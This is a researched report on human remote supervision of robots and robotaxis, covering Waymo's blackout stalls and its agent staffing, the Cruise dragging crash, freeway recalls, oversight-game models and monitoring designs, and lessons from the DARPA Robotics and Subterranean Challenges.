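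Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. The company detected dark traffic signals from noon, and for several hours its cars handled them without notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests rose far above their usual number and agents took longer to answer. Cars that had requested confirmation stayed where they were, some at intersections, until an agent answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and brought more cars back to its depots or had them park. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

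A total of 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. According to the filing, the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as congestion or the behavior of other drivers. The stops averaged between two and three per minute over the 11 hours, but this average doesn't show how high the rate was in the worst hour.

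The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, so the figure appears to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

The stalled cars also delayed emergency services. SFCTA's account of a city hearing on March 2, 2026 lists an ambulance that lost 40 minutes and firefighters who were blocked on the way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The published accounts don't give the time of the obstruction near the substation. If Waymo's car blocked the first crews to go there, it did so almost two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain it. But the car may have blocked crews who arrived later.

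City staff also had trouble getting the cars moved. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards. The hotline is a backup for when remote assistance hasn't cleared the road, but both slowed during the same emergency.

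Waymo's public statements about these delays were cautious at first. At a regulatory conference on January 9, its representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). In the later filing, the company mentioned two cars that first responders had moved by hand but declined to speculate about the responders' experience. At the March hearing, it apologized but still wouldn't tell the city supervisors how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

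### How many people were there to answer?

Waymo's head of operations told Senator Markey in a letter on February 17, 2026 that about 70 remote-assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time. Roughly half are in the Philippines and the rest are in the United States. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day, puts the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, which is about 43 per agent on duty. However, KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 agents in total, which would mean far fewer on any one shift. Waymo hasn't said how many agents were working on the evening of the blackout.

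A ratio of 43 to one may be adequate, because Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously and, according to the letter, the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers. But cars that requested confirmation at a dark signal waited for an agent, so staffing that was adequate when cars resolved most requests themselves could become inadequate within minutes. If each such request took an agent 30 seconds, as assumed above, 829 cars would fully occupy 70 agents by each sending one about every six minutes, even with no requests from other cities.

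Outsiders can't check how close this is to what happened, or calculate how many agents Waymo would have needed that evening, because Waymo treats its request rates as trade secrets. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office.

### Did the mobile network fail as well?

A car waiting for a busy agent looks the same from the street as one that has lost its connection. In the commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested that the power cut might have taken down wireless communications, so that the cars couldn't receive help. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Poor queue management can cause longer delays than a shortage of agents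 alone would.

It hasn't been established whether network congestion or lost coverage played a part. Waymo told the regulator that the cause was the volume of requests, and didn't mention network trouble in its answer about the blackout. In its account, agents kept answering, only more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of communication. Partial network trouble is still possible. Mobile masts often run on batteries for some hours after a power cut, so a problem that began late in the afternoon would fit either failing masts or a growing number of requests.

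The two causes could also have reinforced each other. If slow video had made each request take 45 seconds instead of 30, 70 agents could have answered 93 requests per minute instead of 140. Waymo hasn't published its records of when each request left a car, reached an agent and received an answer, which would show how much of the delay came from the network.

### More staff and reserve capacity

The simplest remedy is to hire more agents. In the example of 1,000 cars, a company would need more than 125 agents to keep up with one request per car every four minutes, and about 500 to answer every car within a minute if all sent requests at once. On an ordinary day, 17 would be busy. Few companies would pay hundreds of people to wait for a rare event, and even a large staff could be too small for an earthquake.

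On-call staff cost less, but they have to log in quickly. Most of the example's backlog builds up in ten minutes, so agents who took half an hour would find the streets already blocked. They also need the right training, since Waymo lets agents answer only the types of request they are certified for. The company told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. Cummings, who now directs a robotics center at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In a Reuters report republished by the Cyprus Mail, she and Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also said that companies should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

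A company can also create reserve capacity by taking cars off the road. In the example, 70 agents can keep up with one request per car every four minutes only if fewer than 560 cars are driving. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available when necessary, according to its letter to the senator. This works best before a queue forms, because a car already waiting at an intersection needs an answer before it can return. Waymo had several hours of warning in San Francisco. It began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m., but only because its own facilities had lost power. It has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner.

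KQED reported that a 2024 California law gave driverless-car companies until July 1, 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A separate team for this line would help even if many cars were waiting for remote assistance, but only if that team could also get the cars to move.

### Grouped answers

Many of the requests on December 20 must have been about the same few hundred intersections. If an average of ten cars sent a request about each dark signal, and one answer served all ten, the example would need about 13 agents instead of 125. Software could also put the most harmful blockages first. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case. The fan-out formula doesn't cover cars that block each other,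 because Crandall and colleagues limit it to robots whose performance doesn't depend on one another.

Only some of an agent's answers are suitable for sharing among cars. "This signal is out" may stay true for hours, but "you can cross now" may be false for the next car. A mistake in a shared answer also affects every car that receives it, so an agent who wrongly reports that a working signal is out could send ten cars through a red light instead of one. Each car would therefore still need to check the signal and traffic itself.

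Waymo's new system for marking a blackout region is a form of grouped answer. It tells the cars that the power is out across an area, so they have less reason to request confirmation at each intersection. Waymo said the system is meant to let the cars drive "more decisively". Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but a human will also check fewer crossings.

### What evidence would justify fewer human checks?

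The 7,000 dark signals are the most obvious evidence in Waymo's favor. If they were 7,000 independent crossings without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors would be below about one in 2,300, with 95% confidence. At that limit, an evening like December 20 could still include three serious errors. To show a rate below one in 100,000, Waymo would need about 300,000 crossings without a serious error. Humans also confirmed an unknown number of the 7,000 crossings, so the total can't show how well the cars would have done alone.

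A better test would sample the cases in which the cars requested help, since those are presumably harder than the crossings they made without it. For each request, Waymo could compare the car's planned action with the agent's answer and ask independent reviewers to judge both from the recording. If the agents approved nearly every crossing, the reviewers' judgments would show whether the cars' plans were right or hurried agents had stopped looking closely.

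The comparison should also count the errors humans introduce. The senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waiting can also do harm, as the delayed ambulance shows. Removing a check could therefore make the fleet safer overall even if the cars made a few more mistakes at intersections. That depends on how many bad crossings the agents prevent, how many they cause, and how much harm the waiting does. Waymo hasn't published any of these figures for dark signals.

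The tests would also need to include the unusual intersections that a blackout creates. On December 20, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where drivers had to follow the officer instead of the four-way stop rule. A car that knows about the power cut may be more confident that the signal is dark and still miss the officer. Under the old arrangement, it might have requested confirmation, and an agent could have noticed the officer in the picture. With fewer requests, the car has to recognize the officer by itself.

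## What if the robot does not know it needs help?

Under request-driven supervision, a robot may request help because its software has low confidence in what an object is, finds no path around an obstacle, or recognizes a situation on the designers' list. If the software is highly confident that a police officer is an ordinary pedestrian, none of these conditions applies, so the robot drives on and nobody at the office sees the officer.

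### What the requests save

Companies accept this weakness because continuous video is expensive. A robot streaming from one camera at 8 megabits per second, the figure from the Minneapolis trial, would send 36 gigabytes in a ten-hour day. If it instead asked for help every half hour and sent 30 seconds of video with each request, it would send 0.6 gigabytes, one-sixtieth as much.

The saving in attention is just as large. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, requests at that rate kept about 17 people busy. Watching the cars continuously would take hundreds of people, even if each could follow several cars at once.

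### The ceiling on human judgment

Suppose that a fleet meets 1,000 situations in which the robots' own plans would cause harm. The software flags 95% of them, and the humans who receive the requests resolve 99% of those correctly. The share handled is

**0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94**

About 940 situations end well. Humans mishandle about 10, and the other 50 never reach a human. Perfect human judgment would correct only those 10, raising the share that end well to at most 95%. If the software missed half as many hazards, humans would resolve about 25 more situations without becoming more skilled.

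The ceiling is also hard to measure. A company can review its agents' answers and find that 99% were right, but its log of requests has no entry for a hazard the software missed. If a miss causes no crash or complaint, the company may never learn of it.

Making the robot request help more readily would raise the maximum share of hazards that humans could resolve, but the extra requests could make the humans less accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise software agents, in which users who repeatedly approve prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. To use invented figures, if a more cautious robot flagged 98% of hazards but its tired supervisors resolved only 95% of those, the share handled would fall to 93%. The paper is about software rather than vehicles, but a remote-assistance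 agent who approves hundreds of harmless requests per shift faces a similar problem.

### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The main published accounts are Cruise's recall report to the federal regulator (23E-086) and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise released the investigation in January 2024 with a technical study by the engineering firm Exponent.

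A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car braked but struck her at about 19 mph, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do. This would normally bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. But the pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stopped again.

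According to Exponent, a camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while the car was stopped but did not classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and investigated before driving on.

Cruise's remote staff received little that could have helped them. According to Quinn Emanuel's timeline, the car sent a three-second, low-resolution clip at 9:29 p.m., the minute of the collision, and a 14-second clip at 9:32. Both showed the collision but not the dragging. Cruise did not obtain video of the dragging until the early hours of the next morning.

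It is very unlikely that anyone at the office could have prevented the dragging. A car that accelerates evenly from rest to 7.7 mph and then slows to a stop, all within 20 feet, takes about 3.5 seconds. In that time, plus the short pause before the car moved, someone would have had to receive the picture, spot the legs at the edge of one camera's view, understand the danger and get a stop command back to the car. A person already watching that camera might have shortened the dragging. Someone opening the first clip would have seen a collision, but no sign that the car was about to move again.

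A rule that kept the car still after any contact until a human had looked at the scene would have helped more than extra bandwidth. The car needs no link to stay still, and the human has no deadline and can take a minute to find the person's legs in the picture. Cruise's recall changed the software so that a car would remain stationary in a similar crash.

### Eleven entries into closed freeway lanes

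Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 because some had driven into freeway lanes that were closed to traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None involved a collision or an injury. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo filed it on November 19 while still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It has kept its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

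California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways on November 11, citing two incidents that Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, dates to November 5 and 6. On the first day, three cars drove into a construction zone. On the second, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department pointed out that both incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

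In describing the filing, Rivers doesn't mention whether any of the cars requested help, and neither does Waymo in its statements in the other three reports. These entries therefore can't count as failures of request-driven supervision or as evidence that it works. A car might have sent no request, kept driving while it waited for an answer, or received a wrong answer. Waymo's records of requests and replies would show which of these happened in each case.

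More is publicly known about what caused the entries that led to an earlier recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that a car might drive at speed into a freeway construction zone because it failed to recognize the zone, or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. These faults need different remedies, because software can't send a request about a zone it hasn't recognized. If it has recognized the zone but ranks another hazard higher, it could send a request, provided its designers made every planned entry into a marked zone a reason to do so. The autumn entries may have had other causes.

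The second recall that Waymo filed on November 19 concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. A hidden officer is a difficult case for any system that requests help based on what it currently detects, because the evidence of a problem is no longer in view. The car has to keep acting on the officer's last signal until it has good reason to think the signal no longer applies.

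### Why a robot may stay silent about a hazard it has found

A robot may also detect a hazard correctly and still not request help. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyzes this problem as a game between a human and a robot that share a goal. In a contextual bandit, the players face a new situation each round, and their actions don't affect which situation comes next. This simplification makes it possible to calculate the best strategies for a single round exactly.

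In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot with a long arm proposes to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its cameras and force sensors can detect whether the bracket under the shelf is sound, but the floor operator can't see this. Only the operator knows how much she values speed compared with avoiding dropped loads, so the robot's software has to work with probabilities for her possible priorities.

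For the operator in the example, the average results are as follows.

| Condition of the shelf | The robot goes ahead | The operator halts it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound bracket | +430 | 0 |
| Collapsing bracket | −840 | 0 |

The robot can go ahead or send a request, and each request costs 100 points in time and effort. The operator can halt the robot only if it sends a request. In the simplest version of the game, she decides in advance whether she would step in, using only her general estimate that 30% of such grasps are hazardous. The expected value of letting the robot proceed is

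**0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49**

This is better than the zero she would get by halting the robot, so she would let it proceed even if it sent a request. A request would then reduce the score by 100 points without changing her decision. The robot therefore doesn't send one, even though its sensors have detected the collapsing bracket, and the load falls into the aisle.

The outcome changes if the operator commits to treating a request as a sign of danger and acting on it. The robot, for its part, has to send requests only when it has found a hazard. When the bracket is collapsing, the operator now halts the grasp, and the team loses the 100 points for the request instead of 840. The robot can't be sure that it is working for an operator who would want to halt, and the example puts the chance at 50%. Even so, the commitment gains the team an average of 96 points per proposed grasp:

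**0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96**

An operator can keep this commitment only while requests remain informative. With the payoffs above, halting makes sense if the bracket has more than about a 34% chance of collapsing. If 30% of grasps are hazardous, the robot could send false requests about most of the safe ones, and the chance of a collapse after a request would still be above that level. If only 1% are hazardous, false requests about just 2% of the safe grasps would bring the chance down to 34%. With more false requests than that, an operator who can't inspect the bracket would do better to ignore requests. Real hazards are usually rare, so a robot that sends too many false requests can lead its operator to ignore the true ones.

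Tong also considers repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn from results, such as a fallen load, and become more willing to step in. The robot can also send a request that the operator ignores this time but takes into account in the next round. Either process can bring the operator closer to the best joint strategy, but the robot may drop a load in the meantime.

The model is a mathematical argument with illustrative payoffs, and it assumes that the robot's private assessment is correct. The Cruise car's software had misclassified the crash, so a promise from the office to act on every request wouldn't have helped it detect the person underneath. A credible commitment helps when the robot has detected the hazard but expects no useful response.

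### Checks that don't wait for a request

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human oversight means little unless people can see for themselves what a system is doing, because current software agents control what people see of their work. A robot therefore needs something other than its main software to decide when a human looks. The table compares how much data each check uses for one robot over a ten-hour day, again with one camera at 8 megabits per second. The frequency of each check is an assumption.

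| Method | Data per day | Average rate | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 36 GB | 8 Mbit/s | Hazards that appear while nobody is looking |
| Requests only: 30 seconds of video every half hour | 0.6 GB | 0.13 Mbit/s | Hazards the robot doesn't recognize |
| Random checks: ten seconds every half hour | 0.2 GB | 0.04 Mbit/s | Most brief hazards |
| Position report every second, checked at the office | 0.007 GB | 0.002 Mbit/s | Anything missing from the office's map |
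| Uploads after physical events: ten clips of 20 seconds | 0.2 GB | 0.04 Mbit/s | Hazards without a jolt, slip or sudden stop |

Adding the last three methods to ordinary requests would bring the total to about 1 gigabyte per day, less than 3% of the data that continuous video would use.

**Random checks** are unlikely to catch a hazard as it happens. With one ten-second check at a random time in each half hour, a three-second hazard has less than a 1% chance of overlapping with a check, and a car driving in a closed lane for three minutes has about an 11% chance. The checks are mainly useful for measuring how often the robot misses hazards. At this rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots would produce 20,000 clips per day. If competent reviewers examined 30,000 random clips and found no missed hazard, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one clip in 10,000 contained one.

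Labor limits this measurement more than bandwidth does, because watching 20,000 clips takes about 56 hours, while the clips don't have to travel over the mobile network. A robot can store its video and upload the selected parts over a cable at the depot. The office should choose which times to sample, because the robot's software could leave out the same scenes in which it fails to ask for help.

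**Alarms outside the main software** can react while the robot is still moving. The position report in the table is about 200 bytes, enough for a location, speed, direction and time. A server at the office can compare it with a map of closed lanes and send an alert, regardless of how the car's software has classified what its cameras see. This works only if the position is accurate enough to tell one lane from the next and the road authority has reported the closure, so a police roadblock set up two minutes ago probably won't be on the map.

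A small separate computer on the robot could also run a simple test, such as whether the robot is speeding up toward an object that a distance sensor has detected. Its alert takes only a few bytes, although a human will usually want a picture as well. The alarm raises the ceiling only if it catches hazards that the main software misses. If it catches 60% of them, the ceiling rises from 95% to 98%. If it relies on the same camera and similar training data, it may miss many of the same hazards. Catching 10% of them would raise the ceiling to only 95.5%.

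**Uploads after physical events** require even less interpretation. An accelerometer can trigger an upload when it registers a jolt, without classifying what the robot hit. A spinning wheel, a sudden tilt or an unexplained rise in motor current can also trigger one. Designers still have to set the thresholds, because a sidewalk robot that sends a clip at every curb would send the office too much useless video.

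After a collision, the robot should first send current pictures, including views around its wheels, and then the recording of the collision. A compressed picture of 100 kilobytes takes a tenth of a second to send over an 8-megabit-per-second link, while a 20-second clip at full quality takes 20 seconds. The robot must also stay where it is until someone has looked at the pictures, unless staying is clearly more dangerous than moving. The Cruise car uploaded clips of its collision but moved without waiting for a human to respond.

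Physical triggers would have missed the closed-lane entries if those cars drove smoothly. Some events, such as an earthquake, would also trigger every robot in a city at once. If 1,000 robots sent full clips, they would put 20 gigabytes onto a network that might already be failing, and the reviewers would face a queue like the one in the San Francisco blackout. Sending one picture from each robot first would cut the initial load to 0.1 gigabytes.

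## How well did people supervise robots when the link was restricted on purpose?

People have supervised robots successfully over deliberately poor links, mainly when the robots could wait safely or keep working between instructions. Most of the evidence comes from two competitions held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ended in 2015, teams guided robots through mock disaster sites while DARPA limited the connection. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, one person supervised several robots in underground spaces that radio signals only partly reached. Teams in both competitions lost time and points because of poor links, but also because of operator errors and overloaded supervisors.

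### The restricted links of 2013 and 2015

The DARPA Robotics Challenge followed the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had exposed the limits of disaster robots. At the Trials in December 2013, teams attempted eight tasks, including driving a car, climbing a ladder and turning valves. DARPA placed a network emulator, a device that imitates a bad connection, between the operators and each robot. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (Szabó, Rácz and colleagues, 2023) gives the emulator's settings, which alternated every 60 seconds.

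| | "Good" minute | "Bad" minute |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate in each direction | 1 Mbit/s | 0.1 Mbit/s |
| Basic delay in each direction | 50 ms | 500 ms |

According to Szabó and colleagues, this hurt the teams more than expected, and several hadn't realized that a limited data rate causes congestion. Suppose a robot sends one 100-kilobyte picture every second, or 0.8 megabits per second. All the pictures get through in a good minute, but only an eighth do in a bad one. If the rest wait in a queue, the picture that arrives at the end of the bad minute is more than 50 seconds old, although the basic delay is half a second. The next good minute clears less than a third of the backlog. If the robot discarded old pictures and sent only the newest, it would deliver one every eight seconds in a bad minute, each less than nine seconds old.

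At the Finals in 2015, each team had one hour for all eight tasks, and the robots had to carry their own batteries. DARPA also changed the restriction. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that operators had a low-bandwidth connection at all times and a high-bandwidth one only periodically. During the blackouts between these high-bandwidth periods, operators received no new camera pictures or detailed scans.

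Scores improved between the two events. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that three of 16 teams earned more than half the available points at the Trials, compared with ten of 23 at the Finals. The robots, teams and link had all changed, so the improvement doesn't show which kind of restriction is easier to work with.

### Fewer pictures and larger commands

The teams adapted by sending less sensor data and giving commands that covered more of the task. Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues (2015), in *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks*, describe how their team turned valves at the Trials. The robot scanned its surroundings with a laser and sent the result as a cloud of points. An operator placed a virtual valve over the matching points and adjusted its position and size. Software at the operators' end then planned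 the arm movements and showed a preview. If the operators approved, they sent the whole movement to the robot and watched for errors as it moved.

The team also wrote software that compressed the sensor data and limited how often the robot sent it. Operators could switch to another camera or change the picture quality during a task. The team designed the system to work with delays of up to five seconds, several times longer than the emulator's basic delay.

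Phillips-Grafflin and colleagues initially aimed for more autonomy but changed course, partly because standard automatic methods couldn't match trained operators at locating objects in the point cloud or noticing that a movement was going wrong. They therefore left those tasks to the operators, while the robot controlled its own joints. Szabó and colleagues' simulation suggests why joint control had to stay on the robot. When they sent velocity commands to a simulated arm over a delayed link, the arm started to become unstable at a delay of about 10 milliseconds, although they suspect that the simulator's own update rates contributed.

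This division of labor can slow a robot down, because a human can't recognize an object without a picture or scan of it. Team IHMC, which came second at the Finals, relied on its operators to match the sensor data to known objects. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, this slowed the robot down because the operators had to wait through several blackouts.

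NimbRo, a German team, used a computer on the robot's side of DARPA's emulator to collect data from the robot and pass them on to the operators. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) explains that the radio link to the robot was fast but unreliable, while the link through the emulator was reliable but narrow. NimbRo came fourth with fairly direct control, using nine people for different tasks, according to The Robot Report. IHMC's operators stepped in when the robot got stuck or predicted a problem. TRACLabs, which kept its operator in the loop as much as possible, came ninth. So a team could do well with more direct control, at least if it had plenty of trained people.

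### What went wrong at the Finals

Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, collected voluntary reports from the teams. The top six teams all made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset. The reports showed that trying to work quickly caused problems for the operators, but Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that fast movement itself made any robot fall. Robinson (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, cites earlier work in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures.

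The robots also failed on their own. Despite extensive testing, three teams had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance. One robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimeters. The forearm motors of some humanoids overheated and shut down.

The link alone caused at least one failure. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that a team lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in an area that was supposed to have full communication. The clock kept running, so the team lost at least a tenth of its hour.

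Atkeson and colleagues conclude that improving the interaction between humans and robots is the most cost-effective way to improve performance. Varga and Haidegger similarly hold that the operator and the interface now limit teleoperation more than the network does. But the teams' reports aren't enough to separate the effects of the operator and interface from those of the link. If an operator hurries to make up for a blackout and chooses the wrong command, the link helped cause the operator's error.

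Atkeson and colleagues' own team, WPI-CMU, decided to work slowly and aim for points. Its first run took almost the full hour, but its robot didn't fall on either day. Its software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings and stopped the robot when they suggested it was about to lose its balance. During the drill task, the software froze the robot when it had nearly pushed itself over, and an operator moved it back to a stable posture. In a rehearsal, the robot got caught on a door frame while stepping sideways. The software detected the force and delayed lifting the next foot, so the robot stayed on both feet.

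In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson and colleagues describe this combination of automatic stopping and remote help as their main protection against failures that would have required someone to rescue the robot by hand. The robot detected the danger and stopped without using the link, which gave the operator time to work out a solution. This works only if the robot is stable when it stops, since a walking robot that freezes with one foot in the air may fall.

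### One supervisor and four robots underground

The Subterranean Challenge left more of the work to the robots. Teams searched unfamiliar tunnels, urban structures and caves for objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. They scored a point for each object they identified and located to within five meters. Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they were on the course. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) says DARPA meant this rule to limit human intervention and push teams toward greater autonomy. Rock, walls and distance restricted the link, so robots dropped small radio relays along the way to extend it.

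Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) describe one 60-minute run in detail in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*. Their team, MARBLE from the University of Colorado, sent two wheeled robots and two four-legged ones into the course of the final event on September 23, 2021. The team found 18 of the 40 objects and came third, while the highest-scoring team found 23. The supervisor steered each robot into the course at its launch and took manual control five other times during the run.

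| Start | Duration | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | 4 min | Steer a legged robot into a narrow cave corridor | Two objects found afterwards |
| 21:54 | 9 min 58 s | Steer a legged robot through fog | Six objects found afterwards |
| 35:04 | 24 s | Keep a wheeled robot from leaving the course | Probably unnecessary |
| 39:24 | 3 min 20 s | Steer a legged robot down stairs | Failed because contact was intermittent |
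| 49:40 | 21 s | Keep a wheeled robot from leaving the course | Probably unnecessary |

The supervisor's five interventions took 18 minutes, or 30% of the hour. Two of them led to eight of the 18 points. The robot couldn't plan a path in the fog, but the supervisor could steer it using small, heavily compressed pictures. Once past the fog, the robot explored by itself again.

The robot at the stairs also needed a human, because its laser scanner couldn't see far enough downward to plan a descent. It could also only walk down stairs safely backwards, which the autonomous software wasn't set up to do. The supervisor tried to steer it down by hand for 200 seconds, but the connection kept dropping in both directions. The link had worked well in other parts of the course. Most of the once-per-second status messages from the other legged robot arrived within 5% of their expected time, even over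 hundreds of meters.

Another team got a robot down stairs with much less communication. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) describes a tracked robot that, at an earlier event of the challenge, descended by itself after the operator had confirmed that it could, then explored about 150 meters of the lower level. A single confirmation can get through during a brief moment of contact, while steering needs a connection all the way down. The stairs and the robots were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

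The attempt at the stairs also kept the MARBLE supervisor concentrating for more than three minutes on a robot that was making no progress. Twenty-two seconds into the attempt, the team's other legged robot slipped on a rock in the cave and fell, which ended its exploration. Closer attention might not have prevented the fall, since people who walked the course later slipped on the rocks too.

### Small pictures and missed objects

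Besides steering the robots, the supervisor helped score seven of the 18 objects, correcting the positions of two and finding five in the robots' camera pictures after the detection software had missed them. The other 11 scored directly from the robots' reports. The team did not decide to send the pictures until the final event, when it noticed spare bandwidth. Each legged robot sent one compressed picture per second at low priority, so that more important messages went first.

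The fleet transferred 125 megabytes in the whole run, including 52 megabytes of camera pictures. Averaged over the hour, the pictures used about 0.1 megabits per second, roughly the capacity of a "bad" minute at the 2013 Trials. That was enough to find five objects and steer through the fog because the objects didn't move and the robot could go slowly. One picture per second would be dangerous for steering a car in traffic.

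The robots also passed six objects that the team never reported. The detection software failed on all six. Information about three of them still reached the supervisor, who was too busy to notice the objects. The other three were in places from which the robots couldn't communicate.

### Team CoSTAR's overloaded supervisor

CoSTAR, a team led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also found that its supervisor had too much to do. The team came second in the Tunnel event of 2019 and first in the Urban event of 2020. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the single supervisor became a bottleneck even when the robots were near the entrance and had a working link. Supervisors were so busy remembering individual tasks that they couldn't oversee the whole mission. This is the team's judgment from its field tests, and the paper doesn't present it as a measurement of workload.

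The supervisor's work grows with the number of robots and reports. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) lists more than 30 sensors and status indicators per robot, or more than 180 for six robots. Setting up and launching four robots involves about 60 tasks. Checking one report of a possible object originally took about 90 seconds, so 40 reports would have filled the entire hour.

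CoSTAR therefore built Copilot, a software assistant that schedules these tasks, performs some of them and alerts the supervisor when a human has to act. The team also put the map, robot status and object reports into one interface, modeled partly on strategy games. This reduced the time needed to check a report to 15 seconds. The team could then make its detection software less selective and have the supervisor check almost six times as many reports in the same total time. In an early run at the final event, CoSTAR sent out six robots in five and a half minutes, less time than it had needed on average for each robot at the Urban event.

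These improvements can't all be due to Copilot, since the team had also changed the interface and practiced for another year. The winning team, CERBERUS, likewise moved its supervisor from several computers to one before the final event. Two strong teams made this change separately, which suggests that switching between screens was a burden.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested their system with up to 11 robots but preferred to compete with no more than six. More robots would have added to the supervisor's workload. They could also have overloaded the network, because robots returning from areas without contact all had stored data to send.

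### With and without contact

The two competitions divided the work between humans and robots quite differently.

| | Robotics Challenge | Subterranean Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People and robots | Several people for one robot, as many as nine at NimbRo | One person for four to six robots in the teams described above |
| What the human did | Located objects, chose movements and checked them | Checked reports, searched pictures and helped robots past obstacles |
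| How often | Throughout most tasks | Manual control five times in MARBLE's run; checking reports throughout |
| What the robots did without contact | Typically finished the current command and waited | Kept exploring and came back to report |

In the Robotics Challenge, a robot that lost contact mostly lost time. Crowe, writing for The Robot Report, describes robots that could open a door by themselves but then waited for the next communication from a human. In the Subterranean Challenge, robots kept searching without contact, but teams didn't score for a discovery until a robot had brought it back within radio range.

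Some of the underground robots operated for long periods without human input. At the Tunnel event, one of CoSTAR's wheeled robots drove 1.26 kilometers, much of it out of contact, and returned. In a cave in California, the team ran four tests in which the operator only started the mission, and the robot covered an average of 400 meters per test. Another team's operator lost contact with most of its robots during a short power cut, but the robots kept going because they and their network ran on batteries.

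The later robots needed less supervision partly because their work was easier. They mostly traveled and looked at things, while the robots of 2015 also had to use tools, turn valves and climb out of a car. The Subterranean Challenge therefore shows that robots could explore with little human help, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have handled tools equally well.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

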